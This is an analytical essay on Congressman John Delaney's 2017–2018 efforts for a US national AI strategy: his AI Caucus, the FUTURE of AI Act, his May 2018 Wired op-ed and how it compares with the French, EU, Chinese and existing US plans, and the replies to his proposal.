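# John Delaney's 2018 call for a US national AI strategy

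## Delaney's work on AI in Congress before the op-ed, 2017 to early 2018

In May 2018 John Delaney, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, published an op-ed in *Wired* arguing that France, China and the European Union had national AI strategies and that the United States needed one too. A national AI strategy is a government's published statement of its goals for artificial intelligence and the funding, institutions and rules it plans to use to reach them. By then Delaney had spent a year trying to get Congress to pay attention to the subject. He had started a group of House members, the Congressional AI Caucus, to learn about AI, and had introduced a bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, to set up a committee of experts to advise the government on it.

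Before entering politics, Delaney co-founded two lending companies, one for smaller health-care providers and one for small and mid-size businesses, and listed both on the New York Stock Exchange. He served in the House from January 2013 to January 2019. On 28 July 2017 he became the first Democrat to announce a run in the 2020 presidential election, so he was already a candidate when he introduced the bill. He stayed in the race until January 2020.

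### The AI Caucus

A congressional caucus, in the sense used here, is a group of members of Congress who share an interest. In the House, members register these groups with the Committee on House Administration. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Member Organizations* (2017), counted about 800 groups, registered and unregistered, and found that the average House member belonged to 34 of them. A caucus can hold briefings, invite speakers, draw press attention to an issue and use its members' personal staff. With narrow exceptions, it gets no office space or public money, and its members may not accept outside funds or services to support it. The Committee on House Administration states in its *Eligible Congressional Member Organization Handbook* (2023) that caucuses have no separate legal identity and cannot employ anyone. A caucus also cannot advance a bill, because that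 power belongs to the standing committees.

Delaney launched his caucus in May 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. In the launch announcement, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, the two named five further members, all Democrats, and gave the goal as informing policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI. (The announcement also has Delaney founding the caucus in 2015. Caucuses must register again in every two-year Congress, so May 2017 was probably a relaunch.)

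Delaney explained the need for an AI caucus in an October 2017 NPR interview, *Lawmakers don't gauge artificial intelligence by what you see in the movies* (2017). He said that people in business, universities and charities were obsessed with the pace of innovation, while Congress spent very little time on it. He had made a fuller case that summer in an op-ed for The Hill, *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*. Congress was largely uninformed about AI, he wrote, and legislators who lack facts tend to pass laws that are irrelevant or extreme. He also pointed out that the issues would not fall under any single committee. That last point is the best argument for a caucus in particular, because a caucus can take up a subject that is divided among several committees.

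Olson recalled in a later tribute, *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, that the caucus motto was "Educate then Legislate". At first the caucus focused only on education. Nextgov reported from the first briefing in June 2017, in *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*, that the group had no clear legislative agenda, which is rare for a caucus, and that Delaney thought it was too early to discuss specific remedies for job losses.

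The speakers who came to educate lawmakers that day were from the industry. According to The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*, Delaney appeared with David Kenny, who ran IBM's AI business, and Dean Garfield, the head of a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Apple. All three played down the prospect of widespread job losses. A group without a research budget depends on outsiders who are willing to talk to it, and companies that sell AI are very willing. But Delaney didn't adopt all of the industry's positions. Kenny had written to Congress to reject both a tax on automation and a universal basic income (a guaranteed payment to every citizen). Delaney told reporters that the government would have to find revenue somewhere if it meant to manage the disruption, and that wage support for socially useful but badly paid work might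 be more realistic in the short term. He was also open to legislation on the transparency of algorithms if companies did too little on their own.

### What Delaney expected from AI

Delaney thought AI would do more good than harm, provided that government prepared for it. He told NPR that innovation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and he expected the same again. But he added that particular people and places could suffer heavy losses even if the total number of jobs grew. He compared this to globalization, which he regarded as good on balance but a failure of public policy, because the government could have foreseen who would lose from it and did too little for them. In an interview with the business channel Cheddar, *Congressman Makes A.I. a National Priority*, he said that 80 percent of US venture capital went to California, New York and Boston, so the new jobs would mostly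 appear far from the ones that had vanished.

The historical premise is weaker than he made it sound, because a pattern in earlier technologies may not hold for one that might do a much wider range of human work. But his practical conclusion doesn't really depend on the premise, since the case for preparing early would be stronger if the optimism about total employment turned out to be wrong.

He was less persuasive on the larger dangers. In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. Delaney disagreed, but treated the remark as a reason for lawmakers to start examining the topic. He told NPR that between the present and a world of killer drones there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention", through programming, transparency and rules that government and industry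 made together. That may be so, but it assumes that the technology would arrive gradually enough for people to notice the opportunities, and that somebody in government would know enough to take them. Delaney had founded the caucus because hardly anybody in Congress knew enough about AI.

The fullest statement of Delaney's outlook from this period is a February 2018 interview with the news site Axios, *The AI-optimist for president*. Axios contrasted him with Andrew Yang, another early candidate for 2020, who believed automation was already causing social and economic decline. Delaney said he did not want to regulate everything, and that each wave of change required an update to the social contract. He thought the country could handle the effect on work. He worried more about technology's effect on children's ability to think freely and independently. He also wanted to extend rules on disclosure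 and truthful advertising to the digital world.

Amazon and a few other companies had persuaded their shareholders to accept low profits now in exchange for long-term investment, which Delaney thought gave them a sizable advantage. Meanwhile, China was spending more on research and the United States was cutting basic research. If this continued, he worried, transformative innovation would increasingly happen only inside the few companies that could afford it. He proposed that the government itself invest in the next wave of technology.

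At least some of the "cutting" was only proposed. An article on the website of Rep. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, describes a White House budget proposal that would have taken about a third of the funding from the National Science Foundation, a main public funder of computer science. Congress can reject such proposals. The same article has stronger evidence for Delaney's point. James Kurose, who ran computer science at the foundation, said it had lacked the money for $174 million of promising AI research in the previous year alone.

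### The FUTURE of AI Act

Delaney introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 12 December 2017, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced the same bill in the Senate. "FUTURE" stands for "Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution". The House text would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a federal advisory committee on AI, a type of panel that advises a US department but cannot make rules or spend on programmes.

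The panel would have had 19 voting members: five from universities and research, six from private industry (at least one from a small business), six from civil society (at least two from civil liberties or civil rights groups) and two from organized labour. The Secretary would have chosen the members with advice from the senior Democrat and Republican on each chamber's commerce committee. Eight federal bodies, including the Department of Labor and the Federal Trade Commission, would each have had at least one non-voting seat.

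The committee was to study how to encourage investment in AI, whether automation would create or destroy jobs, and how bias gets into algorithms through training data, the makeup of the teams that build them, and the places where people use them. It was also to study privacy, ethical standards, and whether consumer protection law had kept up with the technology. It was to advise the Secretary on who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law, open sharing of data and research, using AI to retrain displaced workers, and what AI could do for rural communities.

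The list omits military uses, although the committee could have added subjects of its own. The omission is odd because Delaney had told NPR in October that he would love to see the Treasury report on financial markets, the Defense Department on weapons and the Labor Department on employment, each with its best guesses for the next five, ten and 25 years. The bill does not require these reports, and of the three departments only Labor had a guaranteed seat on the committee.

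The committee would have had 540 days from enactment to report to the Secretary and Congress. The Secretary would then have had 90 days to review the report and send Congress recommendations. Even if the President had signed the bill on the day Delaney introduced it, the Secretary's deadline would have fallen in September 2019.

The committee would have drawn its funding from money the Commerce Department already had. It could also have sought private donations to cover up to half of its spending each year. The bill doesn't limit who may donate, so companies that develop AI could have paid for up to half of a study of AI policy. That seems to me a real weakness in a panel whose seats the drafters had carefully balanced.

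The definitions are broad. "Artificial intelligence" covers five overlapping things: systems that handle unpredictable tasks without much human oversight or that learn from experience, systems that think like humans, systems that act like humans, systems that act rationally, and any set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates some cognitive task. The last category could include much ordinary statistical software. Such breadth would cause trouble in a regulation, because companies would need to know whether the rules applied to them, but it does little harm in a bill that only orders a study, and the committee was free to revise the definitions anyway.

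The drafters defined artificial general intelligence separately, as a "notional future" system whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's across cognitive, emotional and social tasks. This definition is based on outward behaviour and doesn't require the system to understand anything. The committee was to advise on both general AI and narrow AI (systems for one area, such as translation or driving), but none of the listed subjects is specific to general AI, and the list doesn't include Musk's worry about human survival.

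The bill would not have taken the United States very far towards a national strategy. It orders a study but does not require anyone to write a strategy, and it provides no new money for research, although Delaney lamented to Axios two months later that such funding had declined. Its opening section lists priorities (competitiveness, the workforce, unbiased AI and privacy), but only as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force.

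In their press release, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2017), the sponsors complained that no part of the federal government had ownership of AI, and they presented the Act as making the Commerce Department responsible for leading government policy on it. No clause in the bill gives the department that role. It would have hosted the committee, received its advice and passed recommendations to Congress, but gained no new authority over any other agency. Delaney's statement in the same release that the bill "starts the process" is much closer to the text.

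### Support for the bill, and its end

The bill had backers in both parties. Six House members, including Olson, joined Delaney when he introduced it, and *H.R.4625* eventually had eight cosponsors, six Democrats and two Republicans, according to ProPublica. In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined Cantwell. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the bill thoughtful and timely in the sponsors' release.

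Daniel Castro (2017) of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, welcomed the bill on the day it appeared. He said that China, Canada and Japan already had strategies to speed up the development and adoption of AI, and that the United States needed one to keep its lead. He thought the bill, which called for a study, put the country on the right track to a strategy. Alexandra Berge, in *AI Legislation Languishes in Congress*, a column for the National Defense Industrial Association, urged Congress to pass the bill because lawmakers' ignorance of AI was holding back policy and leaving the country at a disadvantage.

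Cheryl Chumley, a columnist at The Washington Times (2018), was suspicious of both the caucus and the bill. She listed campaign donations to caucus members and the bill's sponsors, including $70,600 to Delaney from JPMorgan Chase since 2011 and $388,689 to Cantwell from Microsoft over her career, and asked whether lawmakers with such donors should steer AI policy. The figures don't show that money shaped the bill. Microsoft is a major employer in Cantwell's home state, and a bank has obvious reasons unrelated to AI to support a former lender like Delaney. Chumley would have had a stronger case if she had criticized the clause on private donations to the committee.

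Neither chamber voted on the bill. House leaders referred it to six committees, which supports Delaney's remark that AI belonged to no single committee. This can't have made the bill easier to pass. Its last recorded step in the House was a referral to a subcommittee on research and technology on 22 May 2018. According to ProPublica, the Senate version never got past its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, a database of bills, lists the House bill as dead. It expired with that Congress in January 2019, when Delaney left the House. Congress later passed laws that resemble it.

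While the bill sat in committee, Delaney's emphasis shifted. In 2017 he had based his case mainly on jobs and on how little Congress knew about AI. In a 2018 Bloomberg Law interview, *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, given after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, he began by saying that the United States, unlike Japan, China and Canada, had no national strategy, which had struck him as "a huge problem". He also warned that rivals hoped to use AI and cyberattacks to leap past America's conventional military strength. He said the country was obviously late, but he thought the strength of its companies would help the government catch up.

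## The op-ed of May 2018 and the foreign strategies it cited

Delaney centered his op-ed, which *Wired* published on 20 May 2018, on his complaint that other countries had AI strategies and the United States had none. Two days later a Chinese news report, Huanqiu's *美媒干着急* (2018) (roughly, "American media fret in vain"), went through the argument in order, crediting *Wired* but not naming Delaney.

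Huanqiu reported that the op-ed opened with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose recent visit to Washington had shown how differently the two countries saw the future. In March, France had announced a national AI strategy meant to make it a global leader in the field. China and the EU had taken similar steps, and the op-ed argued that the United States would have to do the same if it wanted a prosperous economy in the coming decades.

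The op-ed gave France the most attention. The French government was trying to predict what AI would do to the job market and to get through the transition first, so that French citizens would benefit. Macron expected AI to disrupt many kinds of business and wanted France to be part of that, because he thought it could not create jobs otherwise. France would spend €1.5 billion on AI research over five years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had urged member states to raise public and private investment and had promised billions of euros for research. China had a plan, backed by massive investment, to lead the world in AI technology by 2030.

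The United States had no national plan for AI, and its government was doing nothing to create one. Americans discussed the future of AI mostly in companies, universities and think tanks, and the country risked letting a few companies control the most basic science of the future. The op-ed proposed that the government examine the facts and look for common ground, expand public investment in research, encourage the public and private sectors to cooperate, and make sure the uses of AI fit American values. Without these steps, the country could fall behind, since China and France already had plans.

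The governments in question had published their plans, which bear out these comparisons only in part.

### France

The French strategy grew out of a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The prime minister commissioned the report in September 2017, and Villani's mission ended the following March (Villani, 2018). Villani wanted to double the pay of young researchers and triple the number of AI students within three years, according to AFP's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018).

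Bareis and Katzenbach, in *Global AI race*, compared the report with Macron's speech of 29 March and found a striking gap between Villani's many proposals and the government's few commitments. Villani wanted to triple the number of AI students, but Macron promised only to double it. Macron also took up only two of Villani's four priority sectors, health and transport, leaving out the environment and defence and security.

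The gap matters most on jobs, where the op-ed held France up as an example. Villani had suggested a public laboratory to study how AI changes work, and trials of state funding for retraining. Macron committed to neither in his speech.

France committed the €1.5 billion from public funds, but only part of it was for research. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) describes it as money to develop AI over Macron's five-year term, with nearly €400 million set aside for project calls and innovation challenges. Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* puts the research strategy at €665 million by 2022, less than half of the total.

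France followed through on its strategy. The OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) puts the budget for 2018 to 2022 at €1.85 billion and credits this first phase with a network of research institutes, funded professorships and doctoral programmes, and a supercomputer.

### The European Union

The European Commission set out its approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April 2018, less than a month before the op-ed.

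The smaller number, about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, is money that the Commission itself controlled, from the EU's existing research programme, Horizon 2020. This was around 70 percent more than before, but it came from a budget that the EU had already agreed. The Commission expected partnerships with industry to add another €2.5 billion, so the "billions" for research in Huanqiu's account are accurate only if they include the partners' money.

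The larger number, €20 billion, was a target for combined spending of the EU, its member states and private companies by the end of 2020. The Commission estimated that Europe had spent €4–5 billion in 2017, so the total would have to rise to about €7 billion a year. Most of the increase depended on national governments and companies, which the Commission could not force to spend the money.

This was already a strategy for the Commission's own work. The Commission wanted to strengthen European industry and research, prepare for social and economic change, and build an ethical and legal framework. It allocated money to research and retraining, and promised ethics guidelines and guidance on product liability.

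The EU-wide strategy was still a proposal. Twenty-four member states and Norway had signed a declaration of cooperation on 10 April, but the Commission still had to agree a coordinated plan with the member states, which it hoped to do by the end of the year. The member states also kept responsibility for education and labour policy, which would have to cover much of the preparation for automation. In an annex to the later plan, the Commission wrote that the April text "proposes a European strategy".

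In the April document's review of Europe's competitors, the Commission wrote that the United States had presented an AI strategy and had invested about €970 million in unclassified AI research in 2016. This is awkward for Delaney, whose op-ed urged Americans to catch up with the EU and two other governments that had AI strategies.

### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists three goals for China: to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to make major breakthroughs and lead in some technologies by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The op-ed described the 2030 goal correctly.

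The evidence for massive investment is much weaker. The large sums in the plan are targets for the size of the core AI industry, not government spending: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030. The section on resources contains no budget. Officials are to make full use of existing funds and draw in private capital, with the market in the dominant role.

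In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. They took the finance ministry's research totals for that year and used grant records and funding calls to estimate that AI received 1 to 3 percent of spending on basic research and 3 to 10 percent of spending on applied research and development. That gave $1.7–5.7 billion of civilian spending. They had almost no evidence on military spending, and put its upper limit at about $2.7 billion.

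They concluded that China had probably spent a few billion dollars, the same order of magnitude as the US government planned to spend in 2020. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that China was not spending the tens of billions a year that some people had suggested. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, judged that nobody could credibly estimate China's total civilian spending from the available data. In May 2018 there was no good public evidence that China's government was far outspending America's on AI research.

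Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who had helped translate the plan, give a balanced reading of it in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Creemers compared it to a child's list for Santa, with many wishes and little indication of how to fulfil them. But he warned against dismissing it, because Chinese leaders spend political capital on such documents and would put considerable resources into this one. Triolo and his co-author Graham Webster expected private companies, rather than state planners, to lead the work.

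The government also quickly filled in some of the detail. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers the industry ministry's three-year action plan, which set concrete measures of progress. Bareis and Katzenbach cite the plan's target for consumer drones to have camera stabilizers accurate to 0.005 degrees by 2020.

### Whether the United States had a plan

The United States had published a federal plan for AI research nineteen months before the op-ed. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came out in the last months of the Obama administration. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, set seven priorities for publicly funded work:

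- long-term research
- collaboration between people and AI systems
- ethical, legal and social questions
- safety and security
- shared datasets and testing environments
- standards and benchmarks
- the supply of AI researchers

It put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015.

The council acknowledged that this research plan did not give individual agencies research agendas, set policy on the use of AI, or examine AI's broader effects on jobs and the economy. The administration discussed those effects elsewhere, including in a December 2016 report on automation.

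In February 2018, *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* (Metz, 2018) reported that AI experts in industry and universities thought the Trump White House had done little to follow up on the Obama administration's reports. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had overseen the reports, had no director. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer who was running the office, told Metz that the concerns were unfounded.

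On 10 May, ten days before the op-ed, Kratsios hosted a White House summit on AI for more than 100 officials, researchers and business leaders. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) records that he announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the government's most senior research officials. The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities, improve coordination between agencies, consider partnerships with industry and universities, and find ways to open federal data and computing to researchers. AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) presented the committee as a response to recent calls for a formal American strategy.

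The administration also claimed that federal spending on unclassified AI research had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. On a base of $1.1 billion, that comes to a little over $1.5 billion a year. France's €1.5 billion was worth $1.85 billion at the time and covered five years. The comparison is rough, because the two governments did not count the same things and the American economy was about seven times as large, but the United States was not short of public funding for AI research by French standards.

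So the claim that the United States had no plan and that its government was doing nothing was wrong, at least as Huanqiu worded it. The research plan remained in use under the new administration. The NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *November 2018 Update* (2018) mentions work on refreshing it.

But a narrower version of the claim is correct. The committee's tasks concerned research and did not include writing a national strategy. On jobs, the administration had an executive order on apprenticeships and $200 million a year in grants for science and computing education, but these were separate measures without common goals. It had even less on values. Bareis and Katzenbach wrote that ethics and privacy went completely unmentioned at the summit. This is slightly overstated, because Kratsios promised to open up government data without compromising privacy, though only in passing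 in a speech about removing barriers to innovation. France, the Commission and China had all at least promised ethical principles or rules for AI.

People who followed the subject closely were saying much the same that month. O'Brien (2018), in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, quoted Robert Seamans, a former Obama White House economist, who called the administration's record "a huge missed opportunity". But Seamans thought the country did not need a centralized approach. He wanted officials to discuss AI's effects on workers and consumers, and to make it easier for start-ups to compete, so that a few large companies would not control the technology and its data.

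### The contest as the op-ed framed it

In its summary, Huanqiu calls the other countries America's economic competitors. It describes a competition for prosperity and jobs, and does not mention the warnings about military rivals that Delaney made elsewhere. This is a mild version of the AI race, the view that countries are competing to develop AI and that one of them can win.

But economic competition doesn't usually have a winner in that sense. If French hospitals get better at detecting cancer, Americans lose nothing, and they may be able to buy the software or read the research. American companies also benefited from France's push. The French ministry listed Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Uber among the companies that opened or expanded AI laboratories in France in 2018, and Facebook gave $3 million towards the public supercomputer. The White House had signed a joint statement with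 France on scientific cooperation in March.

Countries do compete for scarce researchers, though, and new companies tend to start where the researchers are. Metz reported that important AI research was already moving to cities such as Toronto, London and Beijing, partly because of fears that the administration would admit fewer foreign engineers. That is good evidence for the op-ed's worry about falling behind. But the obvious remedy is a more generous visa policy, which is not among the four proposals that Huanqiu lists.

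### From foreign plans to an American one

Even if every comparison had been accurate, they would not have shown that the United States needed a strategy. Other governments can be mistaken, or may have reasons that don't apply to America. Europe wanted to catch up. The European Commission estimated private AI investment in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. China's State Council admitted that the country lacked major original results and high-end chips. The United States had taken the lead without a comparable plan, although with the help of decades of public research funding, and even Delaney told Bloomberg Law, "I think we'll be fine."

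Citing other countries' plans is also somewhat circular, because each government can respond to the last without anyone showing that the plans do any good. The State Council justified its plan partly by noting that the major developed countries were issuing theirs. Elsa Kania, one of the translators, told Metz that the American reports of 2016 had seemingly prompted China to write a strategy. Delaney then cited China's strategy as a reason for America to write one.

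A better argument is that companies would leave some important work undone, which the op-ed touched on when it warned against letting a few of them control basic science. A company that pays for fundamental research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use much of what it learns, so companies tend to do too little of it. The National Science and Technology Council based its 2016 research plan on this reasoning, arguing that federal money should go to long-term, high-risk research and to uses of AI with no large consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection. Retraining has a similar problem, because a worker can take new skills to another employer.

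The White House accepted part of this. Kratsios told the summit that some job losses were inevitable, but that "we can't sit idle" and hope the market eventually sorts it out. In the same speech he said that the most significant thing the government could do was often to get out of the way, and that command-and-control policies would never keep up with the technology. This is a fair objection to a plan to dictate what companies build, but none of the op-ed's proposals would have done that. Kratsios had also just called for more research money and closer work with industry, so he and Delaney disagreed less than the op-ed's tone suggests.

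Congress can give the National Science Foundation more money and pay for retraining without a national strategy. A strategy can add coordination, since AI cut across the work of many agencies and no single body was responsible for the whole. It can also make the government state its goals publicly, so that Congress and voters can check whether it has met them. The new committee might have provided some of the coordination, at least for research, but in May 2018 nobody in the federal government had set public goals for the rest.

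## The fuller proposal and the replies to it, 2018 to 2020

Three weeks after the op-ed appeared, Delaney presented a fuller proposal at a conference on AI held on 12 June 2018 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He shared the stage with Julia Powles, who studied technology law at New York University, and Nicolas Miailhe, the French co-founder of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. According to the transcript, *The Dawn of a New Era* (Brookings Institution, 2018), the moderator asked whether legislators were ready to deal with AI. Delaney said they were not, citing a recent Senate hearing with Facebook, and that the country needed some direction from the top. He then described a strategy with four parts.

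He put consumer protection first and called it the most important issue. He wanted a kind of bill of rights that told people what the government would do for them when they dealt with technology companies. One of his examples was political advertising. The law required him to say who had paid for his campaign's television and radio ads, but not its online ads, and he thought this was why Russia had used social media to interfere in the last election. Another example was facial recognition on phones. The same camera can detect a smile during a film, and a company or a campaign could use that reaction to choose its next message.

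The second part was competitiveness. The government would invest in basic research so that the most advanced technology, and the jobs that came from selling it, stayed in the United States. The third part, on the future of work, covered how AI would create and disrupt jobs and whether schools and training programmes were teaching the right skills. The fourth was security. Delaney feared that terrorists and other hostile groups could use powerful technology to cancel out America's advantage in conventional weapons, and he doubted that the country had prepared. He said it had not even spent the $6–10 billion needed to protect its electricity grid.

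Two of these parts, consumer protection and security, went beyond the op-ed's proposals. The op-ed had asked that uses of AI fit American values, and the part on consumer protection made that request somewhat more specific. The part on security covered a subject that Huanqiu's account of the op-ed doesn't mention.

### Goals first, rules later

Delaney wanted the strategy to state goals but contain no specific regulations. Congress would then write the rules with help from experts, which he thought would be much easier once the country had agreed on what it wanted. He blamed the lack of a strategy partly on ideological gridlock between people who saw no role for government in AI and people who wanted government to do everything.

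This makes some sense, because members of Congress who know little about AI can still decide whether Americans ought to know what companies do with their data. But hardly anyone opposes privacy or good jobs, while people do disagree about whether a company should have to ask permission before it collects data, or who should pay for retraining. A strategy without rules postpones those arguments. Delaney also didn't say who would write the strategy.

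Delaney wanted faster action on privacy than this plan implies. In 2014 Ryan Calo, the law professor who later praised the FUTURE of AI Act, had proposed a federal robotics commission that would give advice but make no rules. An audience member asked whether such a body was still useful. On privacy, Delaney replied, "I don't think we need advisory commissions anymore", and he said Congress should act at once. He still saw a use for commissions on how robots would change work. His own bill, which would have set up an advisory committee to study privacy among other things, was still before Congress.

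### Predictions of catastrophe

Delaney dismissed the people he called doomsayers. He said that people like Elon Musk were predicting the end of the world with no ability to predict such a thing, and that building successful electric cars gave Musk no special insight into AI. He expected AI to improve people's lives because earlier innovations generally had.

He was right that success with cars is poor evidence about AI, but that is a reason to look for better evidence and doesn't show that the danger is small. If nobody can foresee how AI will develop, Delaney couldn't either, so his optimism deserved the same suspicion.

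None of the four parts of Delaney's proposal covers loss of control over AI, in which systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them. The security part comes closest, but Delaney worried there about enemies who use AI successfully for their own ends. He had a precedent for covering the subject, since the Obama administration's research plan had included safety and security.

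Miailhe took the long-term danger more seriously. He called preparing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) an act of conviction rather than of science. But he rejected the comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because AI might advance fast enough for the problem to become real. He advised starting with present problems such as biased algorithms, since solving those well would lay the foundation for solving larger ones. Delaney could have accepted all this without changing his mind about Musk, but he did not respond to it.

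### Powles and Miailhe on the four parts

Powles found the four-part strategy "very compelling", but thought that everything depended on how its first two parts fitted together. She warned that governments pursuing innovation often neglect measures to protect the public. She also saw little innovation in the usual approach of letting companies with huge stores of data keep making money from them, and thought different rules could bring more competition. Earlier in the discussion she had suggested levies on data, limits on how long a company could keep it to itself, and far-reaching schemes for sharing it.

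Delaney believed that protection and innovation supported each other. He said it was ridiculous to claim that anything the government did would stifle innovation. He also retold a story from the investor Warren Buffett, whose company owns a large car insurer, in which a driverless car must either hit an oncoming car carrying two passengers and a driver who has had a heart attack, or swerve into a five-year-old girl on a bicycle. Delaney said the public would want to know who had programmed that choice and might stop everything until it found out. Companies therefore had their own reasons to be open.

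This works where customers would otherwise revolt. But Delaney admitted that people might take a while to notice what a company was doing, and until they do, the company can profit from weak protection. Powles's warning applies most to those cases. Delaney ranked consumer protection above competitiveness but didn't explain what should happen when the two conflict.

Miailhe objected to framing AI strategy in national terms. He thought countries had legitimate reasons to compete over AI, because they wanted the productivity and power it could bring. But their strategies reflected different interests and values. An Indian farmer who needs affordable insurance, for example, might accept a loss of privacy that a European would refuse. Miailhe feared that friction between these strategies would be destabilising, and not only militarily. He wanted governments to identify the values they shared and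 turn them into common design principles and codes of conduct. As a first step, he backed Macron's idea of an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science.

Delaney had already told Miailhe, with apologies to France, that he wanted the United States to win in the technology of the future. The two positions are easier to combine than they sound. Retraining American workers and passing a law on political advertising threaten no other country. The danger Miailhe described comes mainly from the parts on competitiveness and security, where one country's gain can look like another's loss. Agreements with other governments might reduce that danger, but the four parts of Delaney's proposal did not include any.

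### Reactions to the op-ed, and parallel calls

Powles and Miailhe were answering Delaney in person. The op-ed itself appears to have drawn few replies. Huanqiu presented it to Chinese readers as a sign of anxiety in the American media, at a time when the United States felt threatened on every side. The article did not mention that Delaney was a congressman with a bill on the subject or that he was running for president, and it did not assess his argument.

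Others were calling for a national strategy at about the same time. *The U.S. Needs a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (Krzanich, 2018) came out ten days before Delaney's call, on the day of the White House summit on AI. Brian Krzanich, who ran the chip maker Intel, attended the summit. He opened much as Delaney would, warning that the United States risked falling behind while China, India, Japan, France and the EU made bold plans. But his two priorities were public money for research and access to government data. He said he was not calling for "a swarm of new laws and regulations", and he wanted careful study of privacy, ethics and jobs before any new rules. Intel stood to gain from both priorities, because AI research and products run on chips. That doesn't make them bad ideas, but it may help explain why he put them first.

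The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had welcomed Delaney's bill, wanted a strategy that would spread the use of AI and keep restrictions light. In August 2018, New and Cianciolo (2018) argued in *Why the U.S. Could Fall Behind in the Global AI Race* that people who wanted to restrict AI had come to dominate the debate because the government had no strategy. New and Cianciolo opposed three popular ideas: making companies disclose their source code, making them explain how their algorithms reach decisions, and creating a single regulator for AI. They preferred "algorithmic accountability", under which a company that uses an algorithm must check that it works as intended and correct any harm it does.

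In December, the Center published its full plan, *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (New, 2018), with six goals and 40 recommendations. Joshua New expected the largest gains to go to the many organisations that use AI rather than the companies that build it, so he wanted the government to speed up adoption, including in its own agencies. He asked Congress for at least $200 million more a year for AI research at the National Science Foundation and for more visas for skilled foreigners. He thought AI that replaces workers deserved at least as much research support as AI that assists them, because it does more for productivity. He also urged Congress to reject general transparency requirements for algorithms and privacy laws that would make companies get people's permission before sharing their data. This is close to what Powles had warned about, a plan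 for innovation that treats privacy largely as a burden.

Both sides used driverless cars as an example. Delaney wanted the public to understand exactly how a car would choose whom to hit. New and Cianciolo thought it would be a terrible idea to put explanation ahead of accuracy in such cars, because a car even slightly worse at recognising pedestrians could be very dangerous. They have the better argument here, since a car will meet far more pedestrians than moral dilemmas. Decisions about bail or loans are different, because the person affected may need an explanation to challenge the result. New and Cianciolo accepted that explanations were already standard in criminal justice and consumer finance.

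Delaney, Krzanich and New all wanted a national AI strategy and more research money, but they agreed less than it seemed. A strategy written by New would have ruled out some of the protections that Delaney put first.

Delaney had closer allies in the House. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and the Democrat Robin Kelly led a subcommittee that held hearings on AI in 2018. In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) recommended above all that the government spend more on research. They also wanted agencies to update privacy rules that AI had made outdated, and to ensure that people could inspect any algorithm used for important decisions about individuals. They called for political leadership from Congress and the White House, but did not make a single national strategy their central proposal.

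### The case against national strategies

Esposito, Tse and Entsminger (2018), two founders of the company Nexus FrontierTech and one of its researchers, argued in October 2018 that a national approach might be neither necessary nor wise. Data flows across borders, they wrote, and algorithms may develop the biases of a particular country if governments don't share data internationally. Treating certain chips as proprietary could slow innovation everywhere. National programmes also compete for the same small pool of researchers. Esposito and his co-authors wanted governments and the leading companies to coordinate instead, and thought that superintelligence, if it came, should be a global public good.

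These arguments are strong against barriers to trade and immigration, which the three authors singled out as harmful, but weaker against Delaney, who proposed none. The authors also conceded that the first country to succeed would probably capture most of AI's value. They would have done better to dispute this claim, because if it is true, every government has a powerful reason to put its own programme first, and appeals to cooperate will not change that.

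They counted the United States among the countries that already had a national AI strategy. Delaney had complained in May that it had none, and in December New still said that it lacked a comprehensive one. They evidently did not all mean the same thing by "strategy".

### The Sputnik comparison

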